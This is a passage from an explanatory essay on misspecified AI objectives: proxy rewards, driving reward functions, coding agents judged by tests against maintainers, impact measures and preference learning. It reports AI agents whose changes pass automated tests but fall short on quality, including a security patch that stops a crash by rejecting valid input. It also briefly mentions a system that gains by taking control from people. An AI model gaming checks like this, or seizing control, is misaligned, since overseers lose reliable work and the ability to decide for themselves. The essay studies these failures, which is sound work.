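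He also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes every true utility that has a minimum. Proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad the world can get. For example, suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states as before, so maximising happiness still takes the world from (3, 3) to a state that people like less. But compactness now fails, so the theorem about unlimited damage no longer applies.

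Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Since maximising the proxy pushes all omitted features to their lower bounds, it cannot then lead to the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

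In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best point includes beauty. Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), because the start is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails for a start at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Actual Balance therefore gives the right answer in both cases, and the same answers for the version of true utility that has a minimum. It also assumes less about value, because it requires some states to be better than others but doesn't require goodness to come in measurable amounts.

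But Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. The theorem already guarantees that the omitted feature will reach its lower bound, and Actual Balance adds that every such state is worse than the present. The open question is whether real situations satisfy Actual Balance. Neth finds this plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. His analogy is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers can perhaps make up for each being slightly less significant, but no number of papers will make up for their being worthless.

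Neth also compares the proxy with the alternatives. In the example, the best point is worth about 2.4 more than the point the proxy leads to, so people who could find and maximise true utility should be willing to give up as much as that amount of utility to do so. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

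Driving is a good practical test because people broadly agree about what they want from it, but they want many things at once. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress toward the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in depth, usually by writing to the researchers. They applied eight simple checks to the reward functions.

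One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate the total reward for both cars, and seven of those nine gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

The next check is how often a car can crash before a reward function scores driving below staying parked. Suppose a car gets one point per kilometre, nothing for staying parked and a penalty of P points for a crash. Driving then scores better than staying parked whenever the car covers more than P kilometres per crash. With a penalty of 1,000 points, driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 1,001 kilometres. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even distance for each of nine published functions and compared it with rough estimates for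 American drivers. Even the strictest function scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

These figures describe what driving the reward functions score highly, and the trained cars may have driven better or worse than the figures suggest. One of the papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Small penalties also have a practical use, because a car that gets a large penalty for each crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the driving improves.

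The driving results only partly support the theorem about omitted features. A crash penalty that is too small is a fault in the weights, whereas the theorem concerns things the proxy leaves out entirely. Neth treats wrong weights as a different kind of proxy. The theorem better fits another fault that Knox and colleagues describe, in which a reward function counts progress but leaves out the passengers' experience. The car may then accelerate and brake harshly, because driving smoothly takes longer and adds nothing to the reward.

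Developers often make the problem worse by adding shaping rewards, which are hints about how to behave. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used them, for example to reward staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in depth, including eight of these 13, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was the real goal and which was only a hint.

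Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had each written a reward function, trained a car with it, looked at what went wrong and adjusted the numbers until the driving seemed satisfactory. This probably removes the most obvious faults, but it also fits the reward to the situations and learning method that the team happened to test, and nobody knows how well it will work elsewhere. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate a driving reward apart from these manual checks, and judged some of them impractical for a task this complex.

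### Code that passes its tests

The comparison is more direct in software, because the same work can get both an automatic score and a human verdict. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a project, and the project's *maintainers*, the people responsible for it, decide whether to accept, or merge, the change. Automated tests check whether the code does what it should, but maintainers also care whether others can read it, whether it has documentation and whether it will cause problems later.

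METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers from 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried each task without seeing the tests the human authors had written. It passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

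The four attempts that passed all the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar standards, and two had other faults such as clumsy code. These faults were about as common among the attempts that failed the tests, so passing seemed to be little evidence that an attempt was free of them, though four attempts are very few to judge from. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

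METR (2026) corrected several of these weaknesses in a larger study. Five AI models wrote 296 changes in attempts to solve 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four active maintainers from three projects reviewed them without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such verdicts vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%.

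Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The gap is larger when expressed as a 50% time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests but about eight by the maintainers' verdicts, although METR warns that such estimates are unstable on this benchmark. Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

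METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected every change that failed the tests. This could be wrong, since OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many tests that rejected correct solutions. METR checked a small sample of 27 problems and found such tests in only one. The findings are compatible because OpenAI had audited only problems that its model often failed.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Its study compares one attempt by an AI with finished human work, and a person would normally get comments and revise the code. Better instructions might also have helped, since an agent can follow a project's style when told to.

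The theorem predicts that omitted features get worse as optimisation continues, but METR's data do not show this. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period. So the models' code seems to have fallen short on what the tests left out, without getting steadily worse. One possible reason is that developers also train their models on other signals, including human ratings. Another is that correct code is often easier to write when the code is readable.

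An AI system can score well on a security repair by giving up something the score doesn't count. Many benchmarks for this work check only whether an input that used to crash the program still does. Researchers at Northwestern University tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs and also ran the tests that the maintainers had written for each repair. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). In one example, from the programming language PHP, a repair stopped the crash by returning an error for any unusual input, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

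Newer models may not have closed the gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company, where requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the fault, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of this difference may arise because an assignment with many tests fails if any one of them does.

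### Adding the missing features to the score

An obvious response is to measure more. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to score whether maintainers would merge a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, which took 40 hours of work per task. The score adds up many weighted criteria, but some are blockers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that failing any blocker gives a score of zero. A blocker prevents the kind of trade in Neth's example. If beauty below 2 meant a score of zero, the system would stop at (4, 2) instead of continuing to (4.25, 0).

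The benchmark takes far more resources than running a test suite, and the claims about its accuracy come from Cognition itself. Whether it is worth those resources depends on how much people lose through the less demanding proxy, a comparison that Neth's measure of loss describes.

A maintainer's decision to merge a change is itself a proxy for good software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by AI agents that were supposed to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. The researchers could check the tests that came with 28 of the changes. For 17 of those, the old, slow code also passed the tests, so passing them was not evidence of any improvement. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 73.5% of a set of AI changes meant to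 tidy up code, and that many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from automatic quality checks, often while removing old ones.

Faults can also appear after a change is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of a change needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. The same agent made most of the fixes to its own changes, so the difference in work for people may be smaller. Still, a system that learned to get its changes merged would be learning to satisfy reviewers, who miss some faults.

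### A general rule against side effects

If nobody can list everything people care about, perhaps a system could follow a general rule to do its task and change as little else as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the system keeps every omitted feature at its present value and the proxy values the remaining features correctly, because any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. But they admit that it is hard to make a system preserve a large and unknown set of features.

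They also consider letting people replace the proxy as the work goes on. People would update it before the system had moved too far, so that the proxy always covered the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees an improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people can react. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a looser version, in which people stop the system when things are getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They would have to notice in time, but some effects take years to appear and other causes can hide them.

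A rule against side effects would avoid much of this work if someone could define "side effect" without referring to human values. Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can. He imagines a system that can only answer questions and has four possible outputs. One turns on a green light, one a red light and one a blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the system's developers can't remember which.

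Armstrong describes a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, by which a system that may turn on a yellow light is high-impact and one that may start a nuclear war is low-impact. The function gives 100 if there is no yellow light in the room during a particular hour and an unimaginably large negative number if there is one. It is absurd, as Armstrong says, but a rule that requires low impact according to every possible utility function would still have to include it. To exclude it, the rule's author needs a view about which utility functions are reasonable.

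His other example is a proposal to measure impact by irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase. Every physical process is irreversible in some respect, by the second law of thermodynamics. A robot that walks past a vase without touching it still permanently changes the air currents in the room. People care about the vase and not the air currents, but this difference isn't part of physics. Someone has to build it into the rule, perhaps without noticing, by choosing which objects the model includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also depends on such a choice, because its list of features contains only things people care about.

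Armstrong concedes that defining low impact requires far less than a full account of human values. People disagree deeply about morality, but hardly anyone, whatever their politics or religion, would object to a robot that avoids breaking vases and ignores air currents. The same definition could therefore serve people with very different ideas of a good world. He still expects the definition to be the hardest part of the problem, because he has repeatedly failed to write one.

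Rohin Shah replied that an informal definition may be enough. Armstrong's counterexamples work by considering every possible utility function, and researchers often make progress on problems that can't be solved in full generality. His example is programming languages, where people get good results despite theorems showing that the general problem is unsolvable. He also thinks a system that has learned to describe the world sensibly probably won't treat the yellow light as a reasonable thing to care about. Shah agrees that someone who wants to be certain to within one chance in a billion would need a formal definition, but he thinks informal reasoning is enough for ordinary justified confidence.

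Armstrong answered that calling the yellow-light function unreasonable was his point, since someone still has to define "reasonable", at least partly. So they disagree less about the examples than about how precise the definition must be. Another critic thought the argument used the wrong measure of impact. A rule could limit changes in the system's ability to pursue various goals later, instead of changes in how well those goals are satisfied now. A nuclear war would then presumably count as a large change for most goals, though someone would still have to choose the goals or weight them.

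Software projects already use an informal rule of this kind: a change must not break the existing tests. The rule needs no theory of value, and it catches many side effects every day. But the PHP repair that broke valid calls passed all of PHP's existing tests. The tests that exposed it were written specifically for that fault, by maintainers who already knew what a good repair had to preserve.

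## What an irrational person's behaviour can and cannot reveal

Even if nobody can write down everything people care about, a system might be able to infer it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this, but it requires distinguishing actions that show what a person wants from actions that are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart, even for a system that knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

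### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In their model, a person has a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants it. The person also has a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all of that person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, a complete description of what the person does in each situation:

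p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's policy π and wants to infer their reward function R. The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. An observer who doesn't know the planner therefore can't determine R from π, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't determine the first number.

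Suppose Mara, an office worker, takes cake at lunch when she is tired and fruit when she is rested. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

| Explanation | What Mara wants | How she chooses | What a system serving that want would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Cake when tired, fruit when rested | Takes what she wants most | Cake when she is tired, fruit when she is rested |
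| Fully anti-rational | Fruit when tired, cake when rested | Takes what she wants least | Fruit when she is tired, cake when she is rested |
| No preferences | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Weak-willed | Fruit | Takes what she wants, but gives in when tired | Fruit |
| Weak-willed with the signs flipped | Cake | Takes what she doesn't want, except when tired | Cake |

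Complaining about the cake afterwards wouldn't prove that Mara is weak-willed, because complaining is also behaviour, and a sufficiently odd planner can account for it. Most people would still say she is weak-willed, especially if she complained.

The ambiguities researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, an observer can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, but this does no harm because the best actions stay the same. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching a rational person in many environments. This may not work with an irrational person, whose planner can be just as odd in the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

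They also consider the *regret* of a system that acts on the wrong reward, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would have achieved and what the system's policy achieves. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. In the example of Mara's lunch, suppose the food she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. A system that always brings cake has a regret of 2 if she wants fruit, which is the worst possible. A system that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever she wants, and no other strategy can guarantee less. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a real system would do this badly.

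### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The result is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method works in every conceivable world. Researchers usually get around these theorems by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely. For example, the hypothesis that the sun will stop rising next Tuesday is more complicated than the hypothesis that it will keep rising, so it gets a lower probability. The same assumption would make Mara's anti-rational and sign-flipped explanations less likely if they were also needlessly complicated.

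Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Mara's behaviour can be used to generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The fully rational explanation needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines that give one point to whatever she does and none to anything else. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to this, and the explanation without preferences needs only the program for her behaviour and a reward of zero. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

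We can likewise get the sign-flipped explanation from the weak-willed one by putting one minus sign on the reward and another on the planner. The two explanations are almost equally complex, so we can't use simplicity to decide between serving Mara's wishes and their exact opposite.

The argument holds in any programming language where it is easy to write a minus sign or pick the largest of several numbers. It can fail in others, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. It also largely holds if complexity includes the time a program takes to run. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This requirement would exclude the rational, anti-rational and no-preference explanations, but not others that divide the complexity differently and make no more sense.

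They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to reflect somebody's view of what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People given a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation of Mara's lunches therefore contains information about whoever wrote it, which no record of her lunches could supply. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sign-flipped explanation remains a problem,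 because it is about as complex as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann still accept that current methods "can perform well on many well-specified problems". Their theorem applies only to methods that make no assumptions about the planner, whereas practical methods make many.

### Noisy rationality and the cake example

The usual assumption is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often, but they sometimes slip, and a costly slip is less likely than a cheap one. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is proportional to

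e^(β × V(a))

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person approaches perfect rationality. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the difference in their values, so a learner can calculate that difference from β and how often the person picks each option.

Suppose someone picks cake over fruit 80% of the time. The odds are four to one, so a learner that assumes β = 1 infers that cake is worth ln 4 = 1.39 more than fruit to that person. But suppose the cake is nearer to the queue, and people's tendency to pick whatever is nearer adds 2 to the log-odds. The real difference is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so the person prefers fruit and would pick it about 65% of the time if both were equally near.

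More data would not correct the mistake. After ten thousand lunches, the learner would be almost certain of the wrong number. Assuming that the person is more careless doesn't correct it either. With β = 0.5, the inferred difference doubles to 2.77 in favour of cake, and no positive β gives fruit the higher inferred value.

If the canteen swapped the two trays, the person would take cake only about 7% of the time, and the log-odds of taking cake, averaged over the two arrangements, would be −0.61. Such an experiment can show that position matters, but not that its effect is an error, because the person may dislike walking and be getting what they want each time. A system that steers this person to the fruit at the far end would be helpful if favouring the nearer tray is a bias and annoying if it is a preference.

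Noisy rationality is still the usual starting assumption. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) says that inverse reinforcement learning methods assume optimal behaviour plus noise. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that training on human ratings also assumes that raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. It lists several known exceptions, including the effects of anchoring, framing and the order of options. If raters tend to favour whichever answer they read first, the order of the answers has the same effect as the position of the trays.

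### Learning from people with biases

One solution is to put a specific bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people care much less about a reward if it is delayed even briefly. In a simple version, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since $110 tomorrow counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will change their mind when day 30 arrives.

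Their test used a small map with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. A "naive" person takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. From the route, the program calculated the probability of many different combinations of preferences, false beliefs, discounting and noise.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café by the long route. A program that ignored discounting inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their program, which accounted for discounting, put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%, because the detour could be explained as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) also thought the person preferred the café, so it isn't clear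 that most people would.

In a separate experiment, people had no information about earlier trips. The 31 who saw the naive route and the 40 who saw the sophisticated one explained it by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation. For example, the person might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The program ranked the explanations similarly. But Evans and colleagues had no independent way of knowing what the imaginary person wanted, so they used human judgement as the standard of success, and they call for alternatives to it.

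Building in the right bias for every situation may be hopeless. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that instead assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

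They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. A neural network acted as the planner, and the learner had 8,000 demonstrations from simulated people on random maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. There were 12 kinds of simulated people: a rational one, five with different biases, and a noisier version of each. To score the inferred rewards, the researchers planned as well as possible with them and measured how much of the maximum true reward this obtained. They also tested how well the learned planner and rewards predicted each person's moves on new maps. The last two columns are for the naive person who gives in to temptation:

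| How the learner got its planner | Reward obtained, average of 12 kinds | Reward obtained, naive person | Moves predicted correctly, naive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Started from a rational planner, then learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
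| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

Learning from scratch gave the best predictions but almost useless rewards, as the theorem would suggest. The network did not have to give high numbers to the squares the person wanted to reach, as long as its planner turned the numbers into the right moves. Adding the mild assumption that people are roughly rational raised the result from 2.6% to 86.4%.

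Shah and colleagues found these results less encouraging than they look, because the network planned poorly. For a perfectly rational person, exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They judged that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Better networks might reduce the loss, and exact calculation itself obtained only 8.7% for a person who chose noisily. All the people were simulated, and each had the same bias on every map, whereas a real person may be patient about money and impatient about food.

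### How accurate the model of human error must be

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's irrationality can help a learner infer what that person wants, as well as hinder it. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating their control over events. They used simulations because nobody could have checked the answers for real people. Finding out what real people wanted would have required assumptions about their biases, which were what the study was investigating.

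The learner knew how each simulated person was irrational and had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions the person had. In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength and with enough data.

A driving example shows why. A simulated driver could have any of four reward functions, which gave different weights to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the behaviour carried almost no information about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged in some cases, but tried to overtake by going off the road when speed mattered enough. In terms of average log loss, the learner put a probability of roughly 25% on the right reward function after watching the far-sighted driver, about the same as before, and about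 50% after watching the short-sighted driver.

This advantage depends on having the right model. When the learner treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, its inferences became far worse, and sometimes it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. But it was often enough to know the type of bias without knowing its strength, and a learner that used the wrong model of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed noise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though they did not test this with real people.

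No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two results that point in opposite directions. The first is that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model that is almost exactly right can still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. They prove this by constructing a hypothetical person who departs from the model's predictions only at the actions the learner happened to see, and they consider such a person unlikely.

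The more hopeful result requires a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. If θ is the true reward and θ′ the inferred one, then on average

(error in the reward) ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the model of the person)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

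They also tested the idea on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players had trouble allowing for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. They found no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate.

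Other theorems are less reassuring about a common error, misjudging how much people discount the future. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that assuming noisy rationality tolerates many more mistakes than assuming perfect rationality, but that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extended this to any error in the discount rate, however small, for a wide class of models. This is a serious limitation because published estimates of people's discount rates vary considerably. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three main models meets the conditions for tolerating small arbitrary changes in behaviour.

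This appears to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect. The results seem to differ because the learner considers different sets of rewards in each case. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad. The theorems with less encouraging results allow a much larger range of rewards, including pairs that look very different but lead to the same behaviour at one discount rate and different behaviour at another.

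How much an irrational person's behaviour reveals may depend as much on the task as on the person. A rough model of human error may be enough when the learner knows that a player wants to land on a pad and only has to find out where the pad is. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) supports this in a different setting, where a person makes yes-or-no decisions and the learner has to infer how the person weighs one type of mistake against the other. For example, a doctor might decide whether to treat patients who may be ill. Clear cases reveal little because every doctor would decide them the same way, but borderline cases show how the doctor weighs a missed illness against unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that a learner can identify this trade-off exactly even if the doctor is not an optimal decision maker. No comparable shortcut exists for learning what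 a person would like from the next ten years.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods treat a person's way of acting as fixed, and studies people who are still learning. A person makes different mistakes in the first week of a job than in the tenth, so a system that pools the two weeks may misread both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) estimates how rationally a rater is likely to have judged each pair of a language model's answers, and gives less reliable judgements less weight when training the reward model.

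This should help if some judgements are much better than others. But if people judge every pair under the same bias, reducing the weights cannot reverse the result, just as lowering β could not rank fruit first. The paper also explicitly assumes that people have true preferences, which cognitive bias can hide. The theorem implies that every method needs some assumption of this kind.

### Dogs, clickbait and normative assumptions

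Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference or an error. Observation alone cannot supply them. In the cake example, one such assumption is that being near the queue does not make food better. Another, in Shah and colleagues' experiment, is that people are close to rational.

Such assumptions can enter a system without anyone noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong compares recognising photographs of dogs with recognising clickbait, two tasks that look alike. Suppose a social media company wants less clickbait in its feed. Its programmers collect examples, train a network to find similar posts, label the results and train it again. They may then examine what the network has learned, remove features that look irrelevant and check its decisions from time to time. They could build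 a dog detector in the same way.

But the labels mean different things. Biology provides a fairly objective definition of a dog, and a programmer who labels a photograph is trying to apply it. Clickbait is roughly something that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see. The company can measure people's clicking behaviour, but by the theorem no amount of data on clicks can establish their preferences. The programmers supply those preferences themselves each time they choose an example, correct a label or decide that the network has made an error. They may be deciding what users ought to want when they think they are fixing a bug.

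Armstrong thinks this method can work and may be the only easy one, but he advises programmers to realise what they are doing, for two reasons. First, their idea of a preference is a collection of rules of thumb, so it will probably give bad results in unfamiliar circumstances and need new patches there. Second, their assumptions may differ from their users'. A programmer who finds celebrity gossip worthless might label all of it as clickbait, including posts some users look forward to all day.

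Even looking inside a person's head may not avoid the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and Bob is playing very confidently. Judging by the cards alone, Alice will probably win, but Bob's confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. Alice matches his bet. She may want money and be going by the cards, or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and be going by his confidence. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but she is acting rationally in both cases.

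If someone could see that Alice had calculated the probabilities from her cards and ignored Bob's manner, they could conclude that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know that one part of her brain represents the cards and another represents Bob. A brain has no labels to suggest this, as variable names do in a computer program. In practice, friends who watched Alice on other evenings would soon work out what she wanted, using the assumptions they already make about people.

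A system that correctly infers what an irrational person wants may still be unsafe. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that such a system can get a better result by taking control than by letting the person decide. Many people would object, but their wish to make their own decisions can restrain the system only if the inferred reward includes it.

### Whether the theorem matters in practice

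People are nevertheless good at reading one another. *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of somebody who turns red, shouts and throws a punch. Observers can see that this person is angry without a theory of how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong attributes this to people using similar mental machinery to judge themselves and others, so that their assessments mostly agree. He turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one human's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about them. This evidence is less reliable across cultures, and presumably also when the other person gains by being misread.

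On this reply, the theorem still holds but is less discouraging. If most people share the missing assumptions, developers can get them by asking people, as the programmers in the clickbait example do without realising it. Language models may also have learned many of them from human writing. The theorem shows that a system needs this information from somewhere, but not that the information is hard to get.

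Another objection is that no-free-lunch theorems rarely matter in practice. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that intelligence exists even though no algorithm can succeed in every possible environment. The reader proposed assuming that human values are fairly simple and that people are fairly good at achieving them. The reader expected the resulting values to be wrong but similar to the right ones, so researchers could then improve the model of human error. Armstrong thought this approach would produce values that the reader would also consider meaningless, but neither of them had a way to test their prediction at the time.

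The experiments give each of them some support. On Shah and colleagues' maps, an assumption much like the reader's was enough to recover most of the reward. But the simulated people were good at their tasks, and the rewards were a few squares on a grid. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, assuming that people were noisily rational could be worse than inferring nothing. This fits Christiano's view that inferring goals can work for driving but probably not for designing a city. A city planner has many more possible aims than a driver, and people's errors about cities are harder to describe.

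A commenter called Veedrac argued that the sign-flipped explanation isn't really a different explanation. A chess computer might look for the move with the highest score. Someone could reverse all the scores, make the program look for the lowest, and run it on hardware that reads plus as minus. The same wires would carry the same signals, so only people's description of the machine would differ. A temperature scale could also give hotter things lower numbers, but this wouldn't make heat a matter of opinion. Veedrac thinks there is likewise a fact about whether a person is happy or in agony.

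Armstrong answered in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a preference is an interpretation of a person, not a fact about the world. An AI system that knew all of social science and could predict people perfectly might still conclude that they are always fully rational, and in his view it would not be wrong. Veedrac found this hard to believe, since he clearly likes some things more than others. Their disagreement may be more about philosophy than about AI systems. Even if there is a fact about what Mara likes, it is a fact about her feelings, and a system that sees only her lunch choices still needs an assumption about how feelings lead to choices.

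Some researchers doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour by norms that people learn from those around them. On this view, acting rationally is another learned script, and people's preferences change with their experience and with the people they are with. The paper rejects the division into planner and reward by Occam's razor, claiming that its own theory is simpler because it needs neither a built-in mechanism for maximising utility nor a separate utility function for every context.

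If this is right, the explanation without preferences may describe real behaviour. Mara may take cake when she is tired mainly because other tired people in her office do. A better estimate of her reward function would then be of little use to a system designed to help her. The system would need to learn which of the office's norms she would want to keep.

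## Hypocrisy as a problem for learning what people want

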